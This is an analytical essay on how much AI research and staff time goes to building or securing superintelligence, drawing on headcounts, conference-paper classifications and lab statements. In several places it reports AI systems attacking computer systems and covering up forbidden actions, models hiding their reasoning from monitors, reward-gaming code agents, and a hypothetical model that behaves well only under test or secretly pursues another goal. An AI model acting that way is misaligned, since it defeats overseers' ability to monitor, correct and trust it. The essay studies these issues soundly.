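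Much of the paper is about what remains unknown. Only scaling has a historical record to extrapolate from, and it is unclear whether today's methods can reach AGI, let alone superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can rule out an acceleration in progress, though they don't predict one. They want forecasting and measurement of AI progress to become a large field of research.

The paper shows that senior people at one of the leading labs think superintelligence is worth their working time, which Sofge could not find at Vicarious in 2015. It does not set out a company plan to build superintelligence, and its fourteen authors are a small group in a company the size of Google. It also gives an insider's view of the industry, describing human-level AGI as "a concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations. The most useful evidence may be its description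 of scaling as "business-as-usual", because if scaling is one of the routes to superintelligence, labs have been following that route for years.

### Why general research might count

People who hold this view argue, roughly, that superintelligence lies further along the same path as AGI and that the same methods may reach both, so anyone who makes general models more capable is working on superintelligence.

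Taken literally, the argument is too broad. Faster chips are one of the three factors in the growth of effective compute, so chip designers and the people who build data centres would count as superintelligence researchers too. The argument also assumes that the methods do lead to superintelligence, which Genewein and colleagues leave open. It is more convincing when researchers expect their work to lead past human ability and choose their projects accordingly.

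Automated AI research is the clearest example. The Information described AI that can improve itself through research as the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. OpenAI says it aims to build a system that advances both deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI act as people intend), "enabling iterative improvements". This means the system should help make its successor. FutureSearch notes that Anthropic has also said it is trying to automate its research and development.

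If either company succeeds, some of that work would also count as safety work, since an automated researcher could study alignment. The company would decide how much of the researcher's time goes to alignment.

Academic researchers have taken up self-improvement too. In April 2026 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, held a workshop in Rio de Janeiro on AI with recursive self-improvement. The organisers wrote that the subject was "no longer a speculative vision" and was becoming a concrete engineering problem. They invited papers on what changes in a self-improving system, when and how it changes, and how people can keep it stable, safe and measurable. Tencent and Meta sponsored the event, and its organisers included ByteDance employees, so it had support from large companies in both China and the United States. Two of the eight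 invited speakers, Jeff Clune and Yuandong Tian, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence.

Judging by the titles in ICLR's *Accepted Papers*, few of the workshop's 110 accepted papers are about Good's intelligence explosion. Most appear to be about systems that learn from their own output to get better at a fixed task, such as converting charts into code, controlling a robot arm, reasoning about patients or recommending products. Only about half a dozen titles concern AI doing machine-learning research, including "Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research" and "Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?". A few are about safety, including one on code-writing agents that game their own reward. The word "superintelligence" doesn't appear in any of the spotlight, poster or short-paper titles.

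Sceptics can argue that a phrase which once meant an intelligence explosion now covers ordinary methods for improving chart-to-code software. The other side can answer that a self-improving AI researcher would need many of the same parts, such as ways to judge its own work and learn from practice without human data. That is a fair point, but it shows only that the papers on these methods might help build such a system. Their authors may have only wanted better software.

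### Is it only a sales pitch?

An obvious objection is that companies say "superintelligence" to attract staff and investors, and there is good evidence that they use the word this way. *New lab lures AI talent* (Metz, 2025) reports that in 2025 Zuckerberg offered the researcher Rishabh Agarwal millions of dollars in stock and salary to join Meta's new lab, which he presented as a place to build superintelligence. Other offers reportedly exceeded $100 million.

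Investors in neolabs may have little more than the pitch to judge. Leonis Capital's analysis, as published by 新浪科技, compares pricing a neolab to auctioning researchers who have left big companies. Without revenue or public results to assess, investors look at who founded the lab, who has agreed to join and who else wants to invest. A high valuation helps recruit more people, whose names support a higher valuation in the next round. A grand mission can help sustain this cycle.

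Altman's own statements give the sceptics some support. About two weeks after he named superintelligence as OpenAI's aim, he had to tell his followers to expect less because of online rumours that the company had secretly achieved AGI, Nolan reported.

FutureSearch goes further and argues that investors in neolabs must be betting against superintelligence. Its median forecast is that Safe Superintelligence will have a model among the world's best in April 2031 and Ineffable in October 2036, with very wide ranges around both dates. FutureSearch reasons that if AI research is about to be automated, OpenAI or Anthropic will have won long before then, so anyone who puts a billion dollars into a neolab must expect today's language models to stall. The argument about investors is clever, although some of them may be buying a small chance of an enormous return. It is weak evidence about the founders.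 Silver can expect language models to stall and still be sincerely trying to build superintelligence, because his plan doesn't use them.

Labs may use superintelligence as a sales pitch and still be working toward it. Drug companies also raise money with ambitious goals, and they do look for the drugs. The important question is whether a lab does things that would make little sense if the goal were only for show.

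OpenAI has published deadlines that it could publicly miss, though it judges for itself whether it has met them. Recursive has published results in contests where other people also compete. According to Amazon, which sells computing power to Recursive, the company's automated research system beat a human record that had stood for two years and set the best results on three benchmarks, including the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. This is a long way from superintelligence, but it is AI doing AI research, which Recursive told its investors it would do.

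Sutskever also behaves oddly for a salesman. In a podcast interview quoted by Mint, he described his company's work as ideas "that I think are promising and I want to investigate", and promised neither a product nor revenue. Investors gave him billions anyway, perhaps because he is famous, but he could easily have promised more.

The reply also applies differently to each company. If Altman had never used the word "superintelligence", OpenAI would still have a programme to build an automated AI researcher, and one could still ask where that programme leads. Meta's case is weaker, because apart from the word, what it calls "personal superintelligence" is a helpful assistant in a pair of glasses.

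## The view that too few people work on making superintelligence safe

Many people who think companies are building toward superintelligence also think that hardly anyone is working on how to control it. They argue that if thousands of people are making AI more capable and a few hundred are working to make it safe, one more safety researcher matters far more than one more capabilities engineer.

### Bostrom's six people

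Around the time his book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Nick Bostrom told the journalist James Pallister, in an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, that "probably about six people" in the world were working on the control problem. This is the problem of making sure that a machine much smarter than people does what they want. Bostrom thought it much easier to build an AI than to build one that respects what people hold dear. He also thought humanity might get only one attempt, because nobody could control a superintelligence once it existed. He attributed the shortage of researchers partly to a "crackpot factor", meaning that the subject had attracted cranks and this had kept academics away.

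In The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising* (2015), Bostrom explained why such a small field was a good place to spend money. He said more world peace would help too, but he could not see how three extra people or an extra million dollars would make a material difference to it. Adding three people to a field of six would have made it 50% larger. He wanted talented people from mathematics, theoretical computer science and perhaps philosophy to work on control alongside the people who build AI, and he did not want AI research to stop.

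80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, now makes the same argument with larger numbers. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* estimates that a few thousand people work on major risks from AI, though not all of them on the danger that AI systems might seek power for themselves. The nonprofit considers this far too few, because even a 1 percent chance of human extinction deserves serious effort, and it thinks many more people should join even if their chance of success is low. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* adds that existing incentives don't necessarily favour work on the most serious risks, which would explain why the shortage has lasted.

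### McAleese's two counts

Stephen McAleese made the most detailed public counts of the field, in 2022 and again in September 2025. He counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs).

In 2022 he defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. He listed the organisations that did such work and estimated the number of full-time researchers at each from staff pages, conversations with employees, publications and LinkedIn. He then added independent researchers and academics the list had missed. He estimated that about 300 people worked in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and governance.

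In 2025 he repeated the exercise with a longer list. He found organisations through web searches and Google's AI research tool, Gemini Deep Research, then visited their websites himself. For each one he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, and made what he called an intuitive guess.

His technical table has 70 organisations and 645 FTEs, or 620 without the 25 at groups that had closed. The largest entries are the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50, and Anthropic, with 40. The non-technical table has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. He rounded the totals to 600 and 500, or 1,100 in all. After a reader pointed out that one organisation appeared twice, he promised to correct the table. Another version of his count has 604 technical FTEs.

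McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to the technical figures from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21 percent a year. At that rate the field doubles about every three and a half years. His two headcounts, 300 and then 620 three years later, imply faster growth of about 27 percent a year.

The gap arises partly because McAleese assumed that every organisation had as many staff in each year since its founding as it had in 2025. His table lists 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind, which began in 2010, so the curve includes 30 people there in 2010. Overcounting the early years makes the growth look slower than it was. Someone who had been in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this research then, against about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. The 27 percent may be too high, though, because the 2025 list includes groups that work on jailbreaks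 (tricks that get a chatbot to break its rules) and other misuse of present models.

### Objections to the counts

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most thorough criticism in a comment under the 2025 estimate. The researcher wrote that McAleese had counted people who work at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. The count therefore leaves out academics who do only safety research in departments that don't use the label. It also includes some employees of safety organisations who do other things, but the researcher expected the undercount to be larger. The estimate also left out many Chinese groups, and it listed 10 FTEs at the researcher's own centre when the true figure was around 18.

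McAleese fully agreed with the first point. He gave the example of someone who thinks of themselves as a language-model researcher and splits their time between testing models and developing methods to align them, and he considered adding an "other" category for such people. He also explained how he had searched for groups and asked for the names of any that were missing. The technical table has only one Chinese group, at Peking University, so it could be missing many others.

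The non-technical figure may instead be too high. McAleese had estimated 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI, which would be about six FTEs. McAleese offered to lower his estimate.

Another reader noticed that the 2025 count had raised the figures for earlier years. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and in 2025 he estimated more than 100 for the same year. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps finding people he had missed, the true figure is probably 50 to 100 percent higher than the current one, or roughly 930 to 1,240 technical FTEs. But the revision is a poor guide to how many people he is missing now, because much of it comes from the shortcut of counting today's staff in past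 years.

A March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), gave a competing figure. Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they employed on safety, and they declined to answer. Olson then turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to the full text in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3 percent.

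Glass.ai's figure is over three times McAleese's for the same companies. McAleese counted 85 technical and 20 non-technical FTEs at the first three and none at xAI. For Anthropic alone, Glass.ai found 119 people against his 40. The figures differ mostly because Glass.ai used a broader definition. McAleese included only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, plus some governance staff. Glass.ai also included people who keep AI tools secure or stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, as well as temporary fellows and outsiders who hunt for bugs. Anthropic objected that 119 "materially understates" the number, because the company spreads safety work across all its key teams. Outsiders can't check this because the companies publish no figures.

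Nobody seems to have published a new count of the whole field for 2026. The existing estimates are hard to compare because each covers a different group.

| Date | Estimate | Whom it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 2014 | 6 people | Bostrom's guess for the control problem |
| 2022 | 400 FTEs | McAleese, existential risk from AI |
| 2025 | 1,100 FTEs | McAleese, AI safety organisations |
| 2026 | 373 people | Glass.ai, safety staff at four companies |
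| After the 2025 count | a few thousand people | 80,000 Hours, major risks from AI |

The field's early size is uncertain too. One estimate is that about 30 people worked in technical safety research in 2017. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives a figure of around 100 full-time researchers on catastrophic risks in 2018, when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model. Nobody disputes that the field has grown. It is at least a hundred times larger than the six people in Bostrom's estimate, but still small next to the rest of AI research.

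### What one more person adds

The neglect argument depends on how fast returns fall as a field grows. Suppose that progress P rises with the logarithm of the number of people N, so that every doubling of the field adds the same amount:

P = k · ln N

One more person then adds about k/N. That is k/6 for Bostrom's six people and k/600 for a field of 600, a hundred times less. On this model the argument was much stronger in 2014 than it is now. Its supporters would have to point to something else that has changed, such as how close superintelligence is, or how much more researchers can learn now that they have capable models to experiment on.

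McAleese's 2022 work contains a different model. He used Lotka's law, an old observation that a few authors in any field write a large share of the papers. The number of people Y who publish x pieces is

Y = C / xⁿ

where C is the number who publish just one and n is a constant. He found that n = 2.3 fitted posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers share their work. If C doubles and n stays the same, the total number of posts doubles as well. An extra researcher would then add as many posts to a field of 600 as to a field of six, and neglect by itself would give no reason to join. But counting posts hides duplication, because the tenth post on an idea is worth less than the first. McAleese himself warned that more posts need not mean faster progress, and that extra people help most when they can split a problem into parts.

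How much an extra person adds also depends on their experience. According to an estimate from April 2026, fellowships that train newcomers to AI safety would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, about twice the number of FTEs McAleese had counted. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Employers struggle to find senior researchers who can work without supervision and mentor juniors. An experienced scientist who switches to safety may well add as much as Bostrom thought, but a beginner waiting for a mentor adds much less at first.

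Comparisons with other fields do little to show how many people are needed. 80,000 Hours compares its count of a few thousand people with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy. A reader of McAleese's count mentioned the UK's roughly 690,900 green jobs. McAleese replied that one could choose almost any comparison, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and Newton discovered the law of gravitation alone. He thought that a few thousand talented, focused people could make progress on a major technical problem. The reader answered that having too few people would be much worse than having too many, a fair point if the worst outcome is extinction.

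### Eight of 620

These counts cover all of AI safety, and only part of that work is about superintelligence. McAleese's table sorts organisations by category, so the figure can be narrowed. The category most clearly about future systems is agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how very capable goal-directed systems would reason and act. Its three active groups are Dovetail Research with 5 FTEs, CORAL with 2 and Orthogonal with 1. Together they make up 8 of the 620 technical FTEs, or 1.3 percent.

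More people used to do this work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation in the table, had 10 FTEs in agent foundations until 2024. It now appears in the non-technical table, with 5 FTEs in advocacy.

A slightly broader category of theory would include the Alignment Research Center, with 4 FTEs, and one person working on provably safe AI at ARIA, a British government research agency. That would bring the total to 13, or about 2 percent. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa* relays a later New York Times report that the Alignment Research Center has eight employees. The center's mathematicians are looking for a formula that would predict what an AI system will do.

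By contrast, the groups in McAleese's table that test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour have 100 FTEs, and those that study how neural networks work internally have about 120. The main dispute is whether these people do safety work on superintelligence. The total could be about a dozen if they don't, and is in the hundreds if they do.

### Does work on present models count?

Safety researchers disagree about this. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes the field as a coalition of camps. Some researchers ask only whether AI models do what they are supposed to do, while others worry about systems that deceive their overseers or resist being shut down.

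Jan Leike has made good arguments both for and against counting work on current alignment techniques as work on making superintelligence safe. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which OpenAI dissolved within a year. They wrote that existing alignment methods rely on human supervision, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. They concluded that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". Someone who improves those techniques may be making today's chatbots better behaved without getting any closer to a safe superintelligence.

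Leike now leads a safety team at Anthropic. According to Transformer, he doesn't think researchers are ready to align systems smarter than themselves, but he thinks it is much easier to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. That model would then work on aligning smarter systems. If this plan is sound, making a roughly human-level model trustworthy is the first stage of making superintelligence safe, and a great deal of work on present models counts towards it.

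The weak point of using AI for alignment research is that the model may not be trustworthy. A model that matched its makers at this research and secretly pursued another goal would be in a good position to hide it. If AI also speeds up the building of stronger models, there may be little time to use it for safety research.

There is also a practical reason to work on present models: nobody has a superintelligence to experiment on. 80,000 Hours accepts that future systems could be so different that some current research turns out useless, but thinks they will probably share at least some important features with today's models. It also argues that a thriving research community will be better placed to respond even if many of its methods become obsolete.

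A method's assumptions are a better guide to whether research is about making superintelligence safe than the model it is tested on. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the highly rated ones, works only when people can judge whether an answer is good. It will fail once the answers are beyond them. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge a matter they don't fully understand. Researchers designed debate for overseers who know less than the system, so testing it on today's models is safety work on superintelligence.

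Funding draws researchers toward near-term work. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. They scored each area from 1 to 5 on whether solving its problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and again on whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The two average scores were multiplied to give the area's "promise". Six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous abilities, and practical work generally scored higher than theory.

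Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and the top-ranked area got its perfect score for importance from three people. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the test also favours quick results. Some areas scored high on importance but low on progress, including eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer. This would be extremely useful with a superintelligence, but it probably needs more than two years and $10 million, so a funder who followed the ranking would not fund it.

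### Anthropic's interpretability team

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network is doing, based on its internal activity. It is a good test case because the same research could serve superintelligence safety or other purposes. Someone who fully understood a superintelligent system's network could check the system without trusting what it said.

Researchers have struggled to fully understand neural networks. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how they first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, but found that networks did not work that way. In 2023 they discovered that combinations of neurons stood for concepts, which lets a network with tens of thousands of neurons represent millions of ideas. By 2024 and 2025 the excitement had faded. Methods that worked on small, simplified networks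 failed on real language models, different teams produced different maps of the same model, and using the maps for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods.

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had changed. For years its main aim had been to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Over the past year it has moved toward research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had similarly shifted a year earlier from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems "on the critical path to AGI going well" (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

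Lindsey gives several reasons. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so someone has to investigate what the models were "thinking". Models are also getting harder to monitor by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic's team therefore wants tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

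This looks like a loss to people who say superintelligence gets too little attention, because an established team at a leading lab has given less priority to the kind of understanding that might have carried over to much smarter systems. McAleese's table lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, all under interpretability, so reclassifying this one team would move five times as many FTEs as there are in all of agent foundations.

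But a model whose reasoning never appears in its written output poses a small version of the problem a superintelligence would pose, because its overseers can see its answer but not how it got there. Tools built for that problem seem more likely to carry over to superintelligence than most work on chatbots. Eighteen months also isn't short on the AI Futures Project's forecast. If superintelligence came in two years, a long-term programme to understand networks completely would probably finish too late. The change is a loss if superintelligence is decades away and current methods won't last, but it could be right if superintelligence is close.

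### An institute for guarantees

The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) want to define in advance what it means for a system to be safe, then design mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before anyone uses the system. They are Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs (which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else); the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start the institute.

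RESI's founders take the history of cryptography as their model. For a long time people invented ciphers, others broke them, and the inventors patched the holes. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined exactly what a secure cipher must do and built ciphers that met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. Those ciphers have withstood decades of attack and huge increases in computing power. RESI sees today's AI safety as stuck in the patching stage. Its founders argue that testing can find faults but can't show that an important class of faults is absent. This is especially important for superintelligence, because a clever enough system might behave well only while people are testing it.

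The analogy with cryptography is imperfect because a cryptographer can say precisely what an eavesdropper must not learn, while nobody has an equally precise definition of acting in people's interests. RESI plans to find such definitions, and its founders count proofs that something is impossible as progress. When asked whether the approach is fast enough, RESI answers, "It has to be", which is more a hope than an estimate. It adds that partial results could help current systems. RESI hasn't yet settled the topics or leaders of its working groups.

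RESI clearly belongs in a count of safety work on superintelligence, and so does the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman announced in September 2026. Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician, had won the Fields Medal that summer and had originally planned to take a job at OpenAI. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that the institute will skip academic peer review to publish ideas quickly. Jackson's *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* adds that Tsimerman's co-founder is Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, that the first $10 million came from the American funder Coefficient Giving, and that research starts in January 2027. The institute is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields. Even two dozen would be three times as many people as McAleese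 found in agent foundations, and many of the hires would be new to AI safety.

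## What published papers show

Papers are easier to count than people because conferences publish lists of the papers they accept. Anyone who doubts a count can sort the same papers again, which nobody can do with McAleese's guesses about staff. But a paper count leaves out whatever the labs keep private.

### How to count papers

Most counts of superintelligence papers use the big machine-learning conferences, which reject most submissions and publish complete proceedings. These counts leave out preprints, company reports and blog posts, and often workshop papers.

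Researchers then define which papers to count, and much of the result depends on that definition. Tens of thousands of abstracts are too many for a person to read, so in recent counts researchers have given a language model the definition and had it sort the papers by title and abstract. A keyword search takes less computing but does badly when a word has several meanings. In a machine-learning abstract, "alignment" may refer to human values or to lining up two images. Finally, the researchers compare a sample of the model's decisions with those of another model or a human reader.

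### A count of 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted every usable main-track paper from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three the ethics of AI. The machine-learning conferences supplied about three quarters of the 69,290 papers.

Silva and Oduro wanted to criticise AI safety, not to measure research on superintelligence. They argue that safety research has overshadowed AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and surveillance, and ignores harm to Black people. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as representing all humanity. Of the safety papers they found, 8 mention race and none names Black communities. Only 11 percent mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

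The researchers used the frontier labs' idea of safety as their definition because they wanted to know which harms it leaves out. It covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. This suits a reader interested in superintelligence better than a broad definition would.

Silva and Oduro sorted the papers in two stages. First, a DeepSeek language model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. They told it to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, because a paper dropped in this stage would not be considered again. The model kept 8,374 papers, 3,172 of them under safety. A second version of the model then read those papers with a much longer prompt and rated how central the concern was to each, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the main goal.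 Silva and Oduro removed the papers rated 1, which left 2,182 safety papers.

| Year | Papers in the corpus | Safety papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers grew 38-fold, but their share grew only about 13-fold because the conferences nearly tripled in size. In 2025 safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers. AI safety is not a fringe subject in machine learning now, though it may have been in 2015.

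### From safety to superintelligence

Most of these papers would be worth writing even if AI never got much beyond today's chatbots. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 72 percent of them. Far fewer cover the subjects closest to superintelligence.

| Safety papers counted | Number | Share of all 69,290 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All safety papers | 2,182 | 3.1% |
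| Interpretability | 761 | 1.1% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 0.16% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 0.05% |
| Deception, dangerous capabilities, control and biorisk | 28 | 0.04% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 6 | 0.01% |

Of the 28 papers, 14 are about models that scheme or deceive, 11 are about tests for dangerous capabilities, 2 are about control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm) and 1 is about biological risk. Silva and Oduro write that the catastrophic risks behind the field's public case are "almost absent from its peer-reviewed output". They call this surprising, and it wasn't one of the results they set out to test, which makes it more believable.

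Together with agent foundations, that makes 65 papers, fewer than one in a thousand. This count is only a rough measure of safety work on superintelligence. The biorisk paper may not belong, because a model that helps someone make a virus need not be smarter than people. Scalable oversight, which includes debate, probably does belong, because it means supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. Adding its 113 papers brings the total to 178, or 0.26 percent. Someone who expects interpretability to carry over to much smarter systems could add that too, which would bring the share to 1.4 percent.

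There were 6 papers on agent foundations in 2020 and about 8 in 2025. Silva and Oduro say that the subject almost disappeared, but only its share of safety papers fell, from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent. The total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282 over the same period, with much more research on attacking and restraining chatbots.

Theory in general has also lost ground at these conferences. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and found that the share of purely theoretical work fell from 10 percent in 2014 to 6 percent in 2024. The number of theoretical papers did not fall, because the conferences grew tenfold. Experimental papers now dominate, and nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, so these conferences are an awkward place to look for research on it.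 Agent-foundations researchers also post much of their work on sites such as the Alignment Forum, which a count of conference papers leaves out.

### How far to trust the sorting

Silva and Oduro checked their sorting by running a second model from a different company, Google's Gemma, on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage. They agreed less often at the second stage, when deciding whether ethics or safety was central enough to keep the paper.

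Raw agreement can flatter a sorter. Cohen's kappa, written κ, allows for the agreement that two sorters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. At the second stage the models agreed 85 percent of the time, but κ was only 0.46, with a plausible range of 0.30 to 0.61. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72 percent of papers. Chance agreement is high because 77 percent of the papers pass the test, and two sorters that pass most papers would usually agree even if they chose which ones at random.

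Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is their weakest label and offer two defences. Another chance-corrected measure, which is steadier when one answer dominates, gives 0.79. One author read the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed at this step and agreed with the study's model on 29. The second defence is weaker than it sounds, because the author applied the team's own definitions and reading only disagreements could not catch papers that both models got wrong.

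The weak label can't have inflated the overall share by much. If the second stage had removed nothing, there would have been 3,172 safety papers, or 4.6 percent of the corpus instead of 3.1 percent. The first stage also tended to keep too many papers. When the author reviewed 30 disagreements from that stage, all 18 errors were papers that the study's model should have dropped.

The counts for the tiny categories are much less certain. Apart from papers about race, the second model rechecked only 100 of the safety candidates. About one candidate in 86 was classified as agent foundations, so the sample probably included one or two of those papers. The true number could be half or double the 37 counted, and this check would not have detected the error. Even double would be only a tenth of a percent of the corpus.

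### Other counts and other definitions

A second count came to similar totals. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its team used another DeepSeek model and nearly the same four classes, so the two counts aren't fully independent. They found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794, or 4.2 percent. The share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS.

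This count includes 27 papers on agent foundations, again 0.05 percent. But it includes 101 on deception, dangerous capabilities, control and biorisk, while Silva and Oduro found 28 across more conferences. Some of the gap must come from 2026, which added 999 safety papers. Some may come from how the two models sorted borderline cases, which is a good reason not to rely on any single small number.

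The post also reports that five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of such links, too few to change the result much. Most of the growth has come from researchers outside the organisations that McAleese listed, so his critic at Berkeley was right that a list of safety organisations misses much of the safety research. However, these researchers are not necessarily working on superintelligence.

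Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how rarely safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They used a broader definition of AI safety, which includes robustness and explainability, and searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 216 keywords. The safety keywords included "testing" and "validation", which are common in machine-learning papers of all kinds, and in a trial the safety keywords matched 41 percent of unrelated papers. A language model then removed most of the false matches, leaving 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 contained only safety keywords and 609 contained both safety and ethics keywords.

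Roytburg and Miller's definition is broader than Silva and Oduro's, yet they found a smaller share, 2.8 percent. Their sample leaves out the 2025 editions of ICML and NeurIPS, when safety was growing fastest, and about half of it comes from language-processing conferences. Although the two teams' estimates of the field's size are similar, they disagree about which papers belong in it. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety. The first stage of Silva and Oduro's classification put only 27 percent of these under safety, with 31 percent under reliability and 32 percent under general machine learning.

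The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses the broadest definition of AI safety research. It includes work that helps AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, once people are using them. That covers robustness, bias and explainability as well as alignment. ETO usually leaves out research agendas, and papers that mainly pose questions for future research are less likely to qualify. *From AGI to ASI* would probably be excluded for that reason, as would much of the research on superintelligence.

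According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, about 2 percent of all AI research. One can work out a rough newer share from two of its later releases. In ETO's *AI safety*, American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, which was 21 percent of the total, so the total was about 56,000. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine were roughly a tenth of English-language AI research, so the whole was about 2 million:

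56,000 / 2,000,000 = 2.8%

| Count | Papers covered | Safety papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| ETO | AI articles in English, 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
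| ETO, worked out above | AI articles in English, 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 3% |

The shares are close partly by coincidence, because ETO counts far more kinds of safety work but divides by a much larger body of research, including the medical articles. "About 3 percent" is the share of a much broader subject, measured in several incompatible ways, so it should not be quoted as the share of research on superintelligence.

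### Why no count covers building work

All of these counts cover safety research. Silva and Oduro's scheme has no class for attempts to build superintelligence, so a paper on AI agents that run machine-learning experiments would normally go under general machine learning, along with papers on learning theory and linguistic analysis. After their first stage, 60,916 papers, or 88 percent of the corpus, were classed as general machine learning or reliability. Any work toward building superintelligence published at these conferences is almost certainly among them.

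Sorting published papers would help only a little in estimating how much machine-learning research is about superintelligence, because researchers who present a faster training method rarely state in the abstract what they expect it to lead to.

ETO counted more than 130,000 articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024, which is the closest thing to an upper estimate of work on building superintelligence. They make up about 6 or 7 percent of AI research, using the same rough total. Including them all assumes that every article brings superintelligence closer, but many presumably just use a language model for some ordinary task. Someone who expects superintelligence to come from a different method, as David Silver does, would count other papers instead.

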